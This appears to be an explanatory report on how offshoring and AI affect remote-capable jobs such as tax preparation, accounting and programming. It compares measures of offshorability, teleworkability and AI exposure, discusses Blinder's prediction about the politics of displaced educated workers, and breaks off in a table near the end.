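# Displacement of remote-capable professionals by AI and its political consequences

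## The question and the concepts behind it

Many professionals, such as accountants, programmers, editors and financial analysts, can do most of their work at home with a computer and an internet connection. Employers can often buy the same work from countries with lower wages, and AI systems now do a growing part of it. Economists disagree about whether the people in these remote-capable jobs are the ones AI will displace. There is also disagreement about whether educated, mobile people who lose work would keep enough political influence to shape what governments do about AI.

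Tax preparation in the United States shows why remote work, offshoring and automation tend to affect the same jobs. A preparer uses wage statements and receipts to work out what the client owes, then completes a form. The inputs are digital or easy to scan, the output is a digital file, and the work isn't physical. A preparer can therefore work from home, and an accountant in Mumbai can do the same job. According to CNN Money (2003), US accounting firms sent about 25,000 returns for the 2002 tax year to India, where an accountant earned about $400 a month, compared with the $4,000 typical in the United States. *Tax return work outsourced to India* (Korry, 2004) put the number for 2004 at up to 100,000. Meanwhile, software such as TurboTax let many people do their taxes without a preparer.

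AI came later and has advanced quickly. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test on 51 personal tax returns of modest variety, the best model computed fewer than a third correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave scores of 60 to 90 percent on different professional tests, in fields including tax and corporate finance. In June 2026 the software company Magnetic launched an agent to handle nearly every aspect of preparing the standard individual return, as Gaetano reported in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (2026).

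### Two hypotheses about remote-capable work

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, had by then generalized from cases like the tax return to a prediction about offshoring. The first industrial revolution moved workers from farms to factories, and the second moved them from factories to services. In *Offshoring*, Blinder (2006) argued that cheap communication had begun a third. He expected service jobs that can be delivered electronically to shrink dramatically as a share of employment in rich countries over several decades. He did not expect mass unemployment, since the two earlier revolutions had moved people into other work.

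Blinder divided services by how much their quality suffers when the worker is far away. Personal services, such as those of a nurse or taxi driver, suffer badly or become impossible, while impersonal ones, such as those of a typist or security analyst, hardly suffer at all. This division doesn't follow education level, since taxi drivers and airline pilots are both safe, while typists and security analysts are both exposed. A single profession can also include both kinds of service. Blinder expected the United States to end up with more divorce lawyers and fewer lawyers who write routine contracts.

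Blinder's argument, applied to AI systems instead of foreign workers, becomes the hypothesis that AI will replace workers in remote-capable jobs first. An employer who already receives all of a job's output as files can change who or what produces them without changing much else.

The rival hypothesis is that judgment and trust protect many of the same jobs. Levy and Murnane made the older version of this argument in a 2006 exchange with Blinder. In *For Now, Middle-Skilled Jobs Are the Most Vulnerable*, they argued that work goes abroad when it can be written as rules, because people 9,000 miles away can follow rules without misunderstanding them. Rules also make work easy to program, which is why basic tax returns went both to offshore accountants and to TurboTax. Higher-skilled work varies from case to case and is hard for the buyer to check. A clothing firm can judge a supplier by sampling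 a few shirts, but a hospital cannot judge a radiologist that way because every image may be different.

Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, accepted that his criterion and theirs overlap, but pointed to statistical analysis, manuscript editing and security analysis, which all take considerable judgment and can easily be done from abroad. Requiring judgment therefore never fully protected a job from offshoring. It gave better protection from the software of the time, because a programmer had to understand a mental process before coding it. Baldwin and Okubo (2023), in *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?*, describe how machine learning relaxed that constraint by letting developers estimate large statistical models from data instead of writing out the steps. A computer may now be able to do a task even if nobody can reduce it to rules.

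The remaining part of the rival hypothesis depends more on trust, because someone has to be accountable for a wrong tax return. In June 2026 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, issued guidelines calling on tax firms to exercise due diligence on AI output (Gaetano, *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*, 2026). Such a rule keeps a person in the process however good the software becomes, but it does not determine how many people are needed or how senior they must be.

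The two hypotheses make different predictions about jobs such as manuscript editing, which can easily be done remotely but require a lot of judgment. If remote capability determines a job's exposure to AI, editors should lose work about as early as data-entry clerks, but if judgment and trust protect jobs, the losses should fall mainly on the clerks. Tax preparation is less useful for distinguishing the hypotheses because much of the work is both remote-capable and rule-bound.

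Remote work and automation need not move together. Baldwin and Okubo distinguish three cases. The two can be substitutes, as when a county government in New York State used an IBM chatbot to answer routine questions about Covid-19 while halving its staff. They can be complements, as when machine translation lets a foreign freelancer work for an English-speaking client. They can also be independent. Baldwin and Okubo plotted US occupations by teleworkability (how far a person can do the job from home) and by an older score for automation risk, and saw no clear correlation. This is only weak evidence against a simple link, because the automation scores predate generative AI and the paper's grouping of occupations puts cooks and construction workers among those who can easily work remotely.

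### The task view of work

Most of this research treats a job as a bundle of tasks, an idea that owes much to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The paper argued that computers substitute for workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication, where "complement" means making workers more productive and often better paid. A technology can therefore take over half of someone's tasks and leave that person better or worse off, depending on how much the other half is worth.

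The usual source for what is in each bundle is O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and working conditions of different occupations. It covers 923 occupations and has data from people in the job or experts on it for 912 of them, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). For tax preparers, O*NET OnLine lists twelve tasks. They include computing the tax owed and checking forms for arithmetical errors, but also interviewing clients about their income, explaining the law, planning for future years and scheduling appointments. Of the preparers surveyed, 65 percent use the telephone daily and 55 percent have face-to-face discussions daily. The second figure includes talk among colleagues, but it still suggests that the job involves more than working with files.

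If a tax return takes ten hours, six of them spent entering and computing figures, software that takes over those six hours cuts the human work per return by 60 percent. Total hours recover only if the number of returns rises to two and a half times its previous level. Demand for computer programs might grow that much if they became cheaper. Demand for tax returns probably will not, since the law requires roughly one per household a year, although lower fees could draw in people who now file for themselves. Under the IRS guidelines, firms should also pass savings from AI on to clients. The remaining preparers would spend more of their day interviewing and advising clients. Workers who did only data entry, often the newest in the office, would have none of these other tasks to do.

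### Exposure, adoption and displacement

AI's "impact" on a job can mean exposure, adoption or displacement. Exposure is how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Adoption is an employer's actual use of AI. Displacement is the loss of paid work, through layoffs or hiring that no longer happens, because a task has moved to a machine or another worker. Employers can be slow to adopt AI even in highly exposed jobs, and widespread adoption can cause little displacement if demand grows or the remaining tasks expand.

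The reception of Blinder's prediction shows how easily people confuse exposure with displacement. He roughly estimated that 42 to 56 million US jobs, or 30 to 40 percent of the total, might be offshorable, including 14 million in manufacturing. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), a rebuttal from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, took him to predict "one of every three American jobs being shipped overseas", though he had estimated only how many jobs were exposed. In 2007 he lowered the estimate to between 22 and 29 percent and repeated that far fewer jobs would actually move offshore. Still, he had invited the misreading by writing of icebergs and of dimensions that "may be staggering".

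Employment figures from those years support the distinction. Moncarz, Wolf and Wright (2008), in *Service-providing occupations, offshoring, and the labor market*, scored 160 occupations for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on four features: how easily inputs and outputs can be sent, how little the worker deals with other kinds of worker, how little local knowledge the job takes, and how routine it is. Computer programmers and pharmacy technicians both received the maximum of 16 points, but between 2001 and 2007 employment of programmers fell by 3.9 percent a year while employment of pharmacy technicians grew by 6.5 percent a year. Employment of tax preparers, who scored 15, grew by 0.7 percent a year. Moncarz and colleagues warned that the scores do not measure how likely offshoring is. For example, software that helps people do their own taxes could shrink the tax preparation occupation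 and reduce the reason to send its work abroad. Neither software nor offshoring has eliminated the occupation. O*NET OnLine lists 90,600 employed tax preparers in 2024 and projects growth of 5 to 6 percent by 2034.

### The political question

Blinder ended his 2006 article with a prediction about politics. Until then, he wrote, stress in the US job market had fallen hardest on people with little education, who are less inclined to use their political voice and less skilled at using it. Displaced workers from "the upper educational reaches" would be numerous and "neither as passive nor as quiet". He expected this to put great strain on open trade.

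Remote-capable professionals differ from the workers who earlier lost out to trade and industrial robots partly in where they live. In Britain, manufacturing employment fell from 7.9 million in 1971 to 2.6 million in 2021, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Anywhere Jobs* (2021), and the great majority of those jobs had been in the Midlands, the North, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Many of the workers stayed where the factories had been. The institute counted 5.9 million British jobs that people could do from anywhere, mainly in London and the South East, where other work is easier to find.

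Across all 160 occupations that Moncarz and colleagues judged offshorable, 54 percent of workers had at least a bachelor's degree, against 37 percent in service-providing occupations generally, and mean pay in 2007 was $61,473, against $41,610. But in the 33 most offshorable occupations, both figures were lower than in service-providing occupations generally: 30 percent of workers had a degree and mean pay was $38,201. If employers move or automate the most exposed work first, the first people to lose work will be billing clerks and telemarketers, not the vocal professionals Blinder had in mind. His political prediction depends on the losses extending to much better-educated and better-paid workers.

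The political consequences also depend on how professionals respond to their losses. They have to attribute those losses to AI rather than to a bad year for their employer, want the government to act, and agree at least roughly on what it should do. People with savings and portable skills may change occupation or city, which Albert Hirschman called "exit", where others would organise, which he called "voice". Even a very vocal group may get nothing it asks for.

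### How researchers study these questions

An occupational index scores each occupation based on its tasks, usually using data from O*NET. Multiplying the scores by employment gives an estimate of how many people a technology could affect and who they are. The scores don't measure whether those people have been affected, and they depend on judgment. Blinder's index gives tax preparers 68 out of 100, tied for 105th place, while the Bureau's economists put them one point below the maximum. The scores may also only rank occupations. Blinder cautioned that a job at 95 is not 5 percent less offshorable than a job at 100. The underlying data can also be imprecise. One O*NET item, on communicating with people outside the organisation, combines meetings, telephone calls and email, although the difference between them matters for remote work. O*NET plans to add remote work as a separate measure in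 a future release.

Regression with controls compares people or occupations that differ in one respect while holding other measured differences constant. Blinder, for instance, found little or no correlation between an occupation's offshorability and its pay. After he controlled for education, the most offshorable occupations paid significantly less. If offshorable jobs also differ in something nobody measured, such as how fast their industries are shrinking, the estimated effect of offshorability will include the effect of that difference.

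Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

If employment of young programmers falls by 10 percent after a new AI tool appears while employment of young nurses falls by 2 percent, the tool's estimated effect is a fall of 8 percentage points. Subtracting the change for nurses removes the effect of anything that hit both groups alike, such as a recession. The estimate is right only if employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. Researchers can check whether it did so before the tool appeared, but not whether it would have continued to do so afterward. A rise in interest rates that hurt technology firms more than hospitals, for example, would bias the estimate.

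The shift-share design measures how hard a national or worldwide change hit each place. A researcher takes each industry's share of local jobs in some earlier year, multiplies it by that industry's change nationally or abroad, and adds up the results:

local shock = sum over industries of (local share of jobs × outside change in the industry)

Suppose call centres lose 20 percent of their jobs nationally. A town with 10 percent of its workers in call centres then has a predicted job loss of 2 percent, and a town with 1 percent has a predicted loss of 0.2 percent. Researchers can test whether the town with the larger predicted loss voted differently. Because the design compares places, it misses any effect that all of them share. It also cannot identify which residents changed their votes, and those who did may never have worked in a call centre. If towns with many call-centre workers were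 already moving towards one party for other reasons, the estimate will include that shift along with any effect of the job losses.

In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns respondents to read different texts. Half might read that AI threatens their occupation and the other half something neutral, before everyone answers the same question about unemployment benefits. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce comes from the text. But the experiment measures opinions stated a few minutes after reading a paragraph, and losing a job is a much stronger treatment than reading about job loss.

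## Which jobs can be done from a distance

Economists have used two measures of whether a job can be done from a distance. Teleworkability is whether the worker could do the job from home, and offshorability is how easily someone in another country could do it for the same employer and customers. The two overlap in office work, but some jobs have only one of these traits. Assembly work can move abroad with the factory but can't be done from home. Kindergarten teachers taught from home during the pandemic, though their jobs could hardly move abroad.

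### Jobs that could move abroad

Blinder's estimate that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs are potentially offshorable comes from his ranking of 817 occupations. He first asked whether the worker has to be near a specific place in the United States. If not, he asked whether the worker has to be near the rest of the work unit, and if so, whether that whole unit has to be in the United States. He used the answers to sort the occupations into four categories.

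| Category | Where the work has to happen | Score | Examples | US workers in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Anywhere | 76–100 | Programmers, editors, data-entry keyers | 8.2 million |
| II | With the work unit, which could be abroad | 51–75 | Most factory workers, accountants, software engineers | 20.7 million |
| III | With the work unit, which must be in the US | 26–50 | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
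| IV | At a specific US location | 0–25 | Nurses, taxi drivers, college professors | 92.6 million |

Blinder and his research assistant then chose each job's score within its band by reading the job's O*NET description. This took a lot of judgment. O*NET rates the importance of maintaining interpersonal relationships at 84 out of 100 for both financial analysts and sales managers. But Blinder scored the analysts 76, because their most important activities involve data and computers, and the sales managers 26, because theirs involve customers and subordinates.

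If only Categories I and II are counted, 22.2 percent of US jobs, or 28.9 million, are offshorable. Adding Category III raises the share to 29 percent. Both figures include manufacturing. The production occupations in Blinder's list add up to nearly 9 million of the 28.9 million jobs, and without them about 20 million remain, or 15 percent of US employment. Only 6 percent of jobs are in Category I, where the worker needs neither a particular place nor nearby colleagues. The range of 22 to 29 percent therefore overstates how many remote-capable professionals Blinder thought were exposed to foreign competition.

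Blinder tested his judgment in two ways. First, he built a mechanical index from five O*NET items that suggest personal contact, such as caring for others and selling. Its rank correlation with his own scores was only 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The index ranked telemarketers 208th in offshorability out of 259 occupations because they mostly sell, while Blinder had them tied for eighth. Second, he hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently. The two agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 cases, but their rankings of the jobs they both considered offshorable had a correlation of only 0.38. The yes-or-no classification is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

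An occupational score also hides differences between people with the same job title. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, dealt with this by surveying 2,513 American workers by telephone in the summer of 2008. They measured offshorability in three ways:

- Interviewers asked whether the work could be done at a remote location or required the worker's physical presence. On this measure, 25.3 percent of jobs were offshorable.
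- They also asked how much face-to-face contact the job involved, whether the work could be delivered from elsewhere, and how much its quality would suffer. Blinder and Krueger inferred from the answers that 27.5 percent of jobs were offshorable.
- Professional coders read each worker's description of the job and rated it on a five-point scale. They put the share at about 20 percent, or 22 to 23 percent with some allowance for better technology.

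The totals are close to one another and to Blinder's earlier range, but different jobs were often classified as offshorable depending on the method. Coders and workers, when the workers were asked directly, agreed that a job was offshorable in only 8 percent of cases and disagreed in about 30 percent. Some of this disagreement is artificial, because Blinder and Krueger split "mixed" answers at random between yes and no, but most of it is probably real, since the differences follow a pattern. Coders rated 81 percent of production jobs as offshorable, compared with 14 percent by the workers' direct answers. For jobs in management, business and finance, the coders' figure was 16 percent and the workers' was 46 percent.

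Blinder and Krueger suspected that factory workers, who do have to be present at the factory, hadn't considered that the factory itself could move. Managers may have made the opposite mistake by thinking about working from home, whereas the coders had instructions to treat supervising people in the United States as a tie to the country. The workers' answers look more like a measure of teleworkability than of offshorability. The coders' ratings are the better measure of offshorability, and Blinder and Krueger also considered the coders more reliable.

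The survey also bears on Levy and Murnane's argument that rule-bound work goes abroad first. Based on workers' direct answers, 18 percent of those who spent most of the day on short, repetitive tasks had offshorable jobs, compared with 32 percent of the others. The coders found essentially no difference between the two groups. Repetition is a crude measure of how rule-bound a job is, and some repetitive work, such as cleaning tables, can't be sent abroad. Still, the result suggests that routine work and remote-capable work are largely separate categories.

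### Jobs that can be done at home

The pandemic made it urgent to know which jobs could be done from home. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified occupations using a rule that anyone can reproduce from O*NET's surveys of workers. The rule excludes any occupation that meets at least one of fifteen conditions. Seven concern the setting: using email less than once a month, dealing with violent people every week, working outdoors every day, weekly exposure to disease, weekly exposure to minor injuries, spending most of the time walking or running, and wearing protective equipment most of the time. The other eight are activities that workers rate as very important, such as handling objects, operating vehicles, repairing machines or working directly with the public.

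Under this rule, 37 percent of US jobs can be done entirely at home. Dingel and Neiman called this an upper bound because the rule's conditions cover what makes working from home impossible but omit much that only makes it difficult. For example, the rule counts 98 percent of teachers as able to work from home, and counting none of them would lower the estimate by about six percentage points. *Who and how many can work from home?* estimated the share for Norway by asking online workers to judge written task descriptions. Its central estimate was 38 percent, with bounds of 24 and 51 percent.

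The rule can also be too strict. It excludes 8.6 percent of US jobs only because they involve working directly with the public, although a lot of that work happens by telephone. It also excludes tax preparers, even though US firms were already sending tax preparation to India in 2003. Dingel and Neiman both judged that tax preparers could work from home when they classified occupations by hand as a check.

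### An accountant, a nurse and a software developer

Putting three workers through both methods shows where they differ.

An accountant uses email, sits indoors and handles no machinery, so none of the fifteen conditions applies and the job can be done at home. The answer to Blinder's first question is also "no", since accountants aren't tied to a US location. But he put them in Category II, with a score of 72, which implies that they have to be near their colleagues, though the whole office could be abroad. He treated auditors separately and put them in Category IV.

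Nursing is easy to classify. Nurses are exposed to disease at least weekly, which is enough to rule out remote work under the Dingel-Neiman rule. They must also work at a particular hospital or clinic, so Blinder's first question places the job in Category IV.

Every computer and mathematical occupation, including software developer, passes the Dingel-Neiman rule. Blinder gave computer programmers, who write code to a specification, a score of 100 because they can work anywhere. He gave software engineers, who also design the system, a 74 because he judged that they need to be with their team.

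The real disagreement over accountants and developers is thus about colleagues. None of the fifteen conditions concerns contact with co-workers, while Blinder's second question is entirely about it. The final verdicts differ more sharply for other occupations:

| Occupation | Can be done at home (Dingel and Neiman) | Offshorable (Blinder's score) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Yes | Yes (72) |
| Nurse | No | No (0–25) |
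| Software developer | Yes | Yes (74; programmers 100) |
| Tax preparer | No | Yes (68) |
| Team assembler in a factory | No | Yes (65) |
| Kindergarten teacher | Yes | No (0–25) |

The assembler and the teacher show a real difference between the two concepts. The tax preparer shows a weakness in the rule.

### Who holds these jobs

People who can work from home are better paid and better educated than people who can't. The 37 percent of jobs that pass the Dingel and Neiman rule account for 46 percent of US wages, so they pay about 45 percent more on average than the rest, assuming equal hours. Nearly all legal and computing jobs pass, as do 88 percent of jobs in business and finance, but only 28 percent of sales jobs and 5 percent of health practitioner jobs do. Dingel and Neiman cite a study by Mongey, Pilossoph and Weinberg, which applied a variant of the rule to individual Americans and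 found that those who cannot work at home are more likely to have lower incomes, rent their homes and lack a college degree. Jobs that can be done from home also cluster in prosperous places. They make up 51 percent of employment around San Jose and 28 percent around Fort Myers, Florida.

Offshorability has a much weaker connection with skill. Blinder found a rank correlation of 0.08 between an occupation's offshorability score and its workers' education, and of 0.01 between the score and pay. Among jobs with at least some prospect of moving abroad, then, the more offshorable ones do not require noticeably more or less skill. The calculation does not show that offshoring threatens all skill levels equally, though it is often read that way, because it covers only the 291 occupations he scored in detail and leaves out most of Category IV, which includes surgeons and cleaners. It also mixes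 mathematicians and programmers with hundreds of thousands of machine operators, so it can't establish whether the offshorable office jobs, taken alone, are held by educated workers.

Blinder and Krueger offer better evidence on that point because they surveyed people in every kind of job. The share in offshorable jobs, by education, was:

| Education | Workers' direct answers | Coders' ratings |
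|---|---|---|
| High school diploma | 17% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree | 35% | 26% |
| Advanced or professional degree | 37% | 17% |

On both measures, people with bachelor's degrees were much more likely to hold offshorable jobs than people who finished only high school. The measures differ for the most educated workers, many of whom hold jobs that they can do remotely but that coders did not think could move abroad. Offshorability also rises with pay up to about $100,000 a year, then levels off or falls slightly. Men and women differ little. Based on workers' direct answers, 25 percent of each held offshorable jobs, while the coders' figures were 19 percent for men and 21 percent for women. Workers under 25 were the least likely to hold offshorable jobs on every measure.

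The share of jobs that can be done at home is higher in rich countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their US classification to 85 other countries and found shares above 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom but below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey. This method assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, which is doubtful for poorer countries. The economist Fernando Saltiel used surveys of workers in poorer countries and put the share at about 5 percent in Ghana and 9 percent in Laos. Dingel and Neiman report that the US classification gives 14 and 21 percent for those two countries.

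### What employers offer

Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, measured where employers offer remote work, whereas an index built from task descriptions can only predict where it is feasible. They trained a language model on 30,000 human classifications and used it to classify nearly 600 million job postings from five English-speaking countries, dated January 2014 to June 2026. A posting counts as remote if it explicitly offers remote work at least one day a week.

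The share of job postings that advertise remote work rose from about 3.5 percent in 2019 to between 9 and 10 percent in mid-2026 in the United States, and from about 2 percent to nearly 17 percent in Britain. These figures understate how common remote work is, because many employers allow it without advertising it. About a quarter of full workdays in the United States took place away from the workplace in 2025. Postings are still a good guide to differences between occupations, since the remote share of an occupation's postings has a correlation of 0.93 with the share of its workers who report working at home in a US government survey.

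Legal occupations had the highest remote share in 2025, and that share had grown nearly fivefold since 2019. The remote share also grew strongly in computing and business occupations. Employers offer remote work mainly to educated and experienced people. In 2024, 23 percent of US postings that required a bachelor's degree offered remote work, compared with 5 percent of those that required no more than high school. The share was about 6 percent where employers wanted less than a year of experience and 32 percent where they wanted seven to nine years.

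The Dingel-Neiman rule gets the broad division right. In 2025 the average remote share was 16 percent in occupations that pass the rule and 4 percent in those that fail. But shares vary widely within each group, from almost zero to 59 percent among occupations that pass and from zero to 38 percent among those that fail. Travel agents fail the rule, but about a third of their postings offer remote work. Kindergarten teachers pass, but have one of the lowest remote shares of any occupation.

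Employers recruiting for the same kind of work differ even more. In 2025 Lockheed Martin offered remote work in nearly all its postings for managers, while Boeing, a competitor, did so in roughly 10 percent. Three years earlier both had offered it in about half. Among carmakers, General Motors offered it in about 36 percent of postings for engineers and Tesla in almost none. Across larger US employers, the firm by itself accounts for 69 percent of the variation in remote shares, and the occupation by itself accounts for 24 percent.

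Hansen and colleagues conclude that in many occupations remote work depends more on how managers choose to design jobs and run the organisation than on technology. Competition for staff also matters, since firms came under pressure to offer remote work when rival employers offered it. Schubert (2026) uses this pattern in *Organizational Technology Ladders* to study the later adoption of AI.

This makes the indices less reliable for predicting who works from home, but it matters less when they are used to measure who could be replaced from a distance. Boeing's managers presumably do much the same work as Lockheed's. A firm that orders its accountants back to the office still receives their work as files, so the work is no harder to send abroad or automate. Remote job postings may therefore miss many people whose jobs are exposed, but they do show which employers are already set up to manage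 work at a distance.

### Why a job done at home may stay in the country

Many remote jobs are only partly remote. Hansen and colleagues judge from reading job postings that hybrid arrangements are more common than fully remote ones, although they did not measure the split. Someone who has to come into a Chicago office for a meeting every Tuesday can't live in Bangalore. The employer could drop the meeting to save money if it is just a habit, but if the team uses it to settle its hardest problems, the job is likely to stay in Chicago.

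Licensing is a firmer barrier. Existing technology would let a radiologist in India read American scans, but licensing rules largely prevent it, so the work goes to cheaper places within the United States. Blinder and Krueger found that coders who classified the jobs rated 6.5 percent of licensed jobs as offshorable, compared with 24.3 percent of unlicensed ones. The gap was smaller when workers were asked directly, at 17 percent against 28 percent. Part of the gap exists because governments license some jobs that have to be done on site anyway, such as nursing and electrical work. But licensed jobs were still less likely to be offshorable after Blinder and Krueger controlled for education, industry and broad occupation.

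Language limits how many foreign workers can compete. India has far more English speakers than German or French speakers, so Blinder and Krueger expected US jobs to be more vulnerable than German or French ones. Language matters most in jobs that produce writing, such as editing, and less in programming.

None of these indices accounts for time zones. When it is 2 p.m. in New York in winter, it is 12:30 a.m. in Bangalore. This hardly matters for a tax return, which can be prepared overnight. But a job full of live meetings is hard to move unless the foreign staff work at night. Countries in Latin America are better placed for such jobs because they share much of the US working day.

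Local knowledge can also keep work at home. A foreign accountant can learn US tax law from books, but a newscaster needs a feel for the audience, which is much harder to acquire from abroad. Blinder and Krueger told their coders to treat such "cultural sensitivity" as a reason to rate a job less offshorable. The same applies to lobbyists and local lawyers, who are valued partly for knowing the people involved.

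These barriers protect workers from foreign competitors, but some of them would not protect workers from software. An AI system can work at any hour and can write in German as well as English. A licensing rule that requires a qualified person to sign the work, however, applies to both foreign competitors and software.

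## Whether AI can do the same jobs

AI can't necessarily do a job just because people can do it remotely. Most researchers study this question by scoring occupations for AI exposure. A few have tested it directly by giving AI agents real paid projects and checking their work.

### How researchers score exposure

The older scores were based on experts' opinions about whole occupations. Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, asked experts which occupations computers could take over, then trained a statistical model on the answers to rate the rest. The experts assumed that computers would remain unable to do creative, social and non-routine mental work. They underestimated generative AI, according to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency. Newer scores show high exposure for writing, analysis and reasoning.

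Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans broke the question into smaller parts. Their method, as Seamans (2024) lays it out, links 10 applications of AI, such as language modelling and image generation, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. Crowd workers judged how closely each application relates to each ability. O*NET supplies the importance of each ability in about 800 occupations, which gives:

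exposure of an occupation = average link between its abilities and AI, weighted by each ability's importance

A job that depends on written comprehension scores higher than one that depends on a steady hand. The score doesn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 OpenAI-led paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human and AI raters went through O*NET's descriptions of work and counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). If an accountant can use such a tool to draft a client letter in 20 minutes instead of 40, letter-writing counts as exposed, even though the accountant still writes the letters. By that definition, 80 percent of US workers had at least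 a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half.

Those scores describe what GPT-4 could do in early 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since built a measure that it can update as AI improves, and Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee have scored occupations at five successive stages of AI capability. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) rates AI systems in nine cognitive, social and physical domains and compares these ratings with what each occupation requires. A smaller gap means higher potential exposure. The gap is smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that people can write down as rules, and largest for work that requires judgment in context, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility. Among broad occupational groups, office and administrative support is the closest match to current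 AI, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

### Why the scores disagree

The ILO brief compares seven sets of exposure scores with wages. Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with pay, so badly paid workers, such as filing clerks, tend to look more exposed. The scores from Felten, Raj and Seamans and from Eloundou and colleagues have positive correlations with pay, of 0.54 and 0.42, which tends to make well-paid workers, such as financial analysts, look more exposed instead.

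This disagreement matters for Blinder's political prediction, which depends on losses among educated and well-paid people. Most scores designed for recent AI support the prediction, but the OECD emphasises clerical work, which suggests losses among the lower-paid office staff who also topped the offshorability rankings.

Researchers disagree partly because they use "exposure" to mean different things. Some mean the risk of automation, some the potential to help workers, and some any change at all. They also look at different technologies. The economist Michael Webb, for example, matched the wording of AI patents to that of O*NET tasks, a method that misses unpatented AI and includes inventions that never reached the market.

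Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yin and colleagues reapplied the *GPTs are GPTs* instructions with three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models' average exposure scores differed 3.6-fold. Scores were stable across models for purely physical and purely linguistic work, and varied most for supervisors and jobs that combine mental and physical tasks. Exposure scores are therefore much less reliable for managers than for translators.

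Averaging AI exposure scores reduces the noise in them. On the ILO's combined measure, business and financial occupations and computer and mathematical occupations are among the most exposed, and nearly all of them are remote-capable. But the averaged scores were designed to measure different things. Frank and colleagues instead weighted five sets of scores by how informative they were. The combination accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, while no single set predicted it well.

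### Why exposure does not forecast job loss

The ILO warns governments not to use exposure scores to forecast job losses. The scores leave out what AI costs compared with wages, whether regulators allow its use, and whether cheaper output would bring in more customers. They are also based on the tasks jobs involve today, which may stop being needed. Typewriter mechanics would have scored low on any such index, since no machine could adjust springs and clean typebars as they did, but they lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters.

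Even a correct count of exposed tasks can mislead. Lund and colleagues discuss a model by Demirer and colleagues that treats a job as a sequence of steps in which AI takes over unbroken runs. Suppose AI can do five of an analyst's ten tasks. If those five are consecutive, the employer can hand over the whole run and check the result once. If they alternate with tasks that need a person, someone has to pass the work back and forth, and AI may save little. Which tasks AI takes over also matters. Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job postings in 39 countries and found that automation predicted job loss and stagnant wages only where it lowered the expertise a job requires.

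The scores can also miss people who will be affected. Accountants, paralegals and financial analysts who lose work will compete for jobs that use similar skills, such as auditing, compliance and project coordination, even though those jobs may not look exposed. The ILO finds that highly exposed occupations tend to share skills with many others, while manual and care occupations share skills with few. This makes moving to a similar occupation a less dependable option for professionals than it might seem.

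Early data did not show employment falling in occupations more exposed to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an OECD study of 23 countries that predates ChatGPT, found no clear relationship between exposure and employment growth. Among occupations with heavy computer use, employment grew faster in the more exposed ones. Gallacher (2024), in *Remote Work and AI*, found that more exposed occupations in the United States also grew slightly faster between 2022 and 2023, but exposure explained only about 1 percent of the differences in growth. Generative AI was too new in 2023 for these results to show much about its effect on employment.

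### Where exposure and remote capability overlap

Gallacher asked whether the jobs that people can do from home are also the ones exposed to AI. He matched Dingel and Neiman's classification of remote-capable jobs to Felten, Raj and Seamans's AI exposure scores for 646 US occupations. The scores run from about −2 to 2, and each additional point multiplies the odds that a job is remote-capable by about eight. Across 22 broad occupational groups, exposure alone accounts for 75 percent of the variation in remote capability. Some of this correlation is built in, because both measures draw on O*NET and count physical work against a job, but the overlap is still large. Baldwin and Okubo had found no clear correlation in US data, but they used Frey and Osborne's older scores.

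Gallacher then added a score for complementarity, which measures how far AI is likely to enhance a person's work instead of replacing it. By itself, complementarity had no clear relationship with remote capability. But among equally exposed occupations, the more complementary ones were less likely to be remote-capable. An increase of 0.1, on a scale from about 0.3 to 0.8, reduced the odds of being remote-capable by about a third. Gallacher contrasts customer service, which people can do remotely and AI might fully automate, with surgery, where AI can help with diagnosis and planning but the surgeon has to be there.

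If this is right, remote-capable workers are both more exposed and less likely to benefit. The evidence is thin, though. The negative relationship doesn't appear across broad occupational groups, industries or cities.

Baldwin and Okubo seem to have found the opposite in Japan, where they surveyed about 10,000 workers in each of seven rounds between March 2020 and June 2022. In 2020, occupations that heavily used telework software, such as Zoom, also heavily used software that automates office tasks. Over the next two years, use of software that automates repetitive tasks grew most where use of telework software grew most, but use of software for managing staff did not follow this pattern. Occupations where a larger share of workers expected to telework also tended to have a larger share who expected AI to assist or replace them (a correlation of 0.86). Baldwin and Okubo cautiously concluded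 that telework and automation are complements.

Both findings can be true because "complement" means something different in each. In the Japanese survey, it meant that firms adopted telework and automation together. In Gallacher's paper, it means that AI makes the worker more productive. A firm could let its bookkeepers work from home, automate half of their tasks and then employ fewer of them. The Japanese survey would not pick up those losses because it covered only people who still had jobs.

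Although remote capability and exposure usually go together, there are occupations with only one of them:

| | High AI exposure | Low AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
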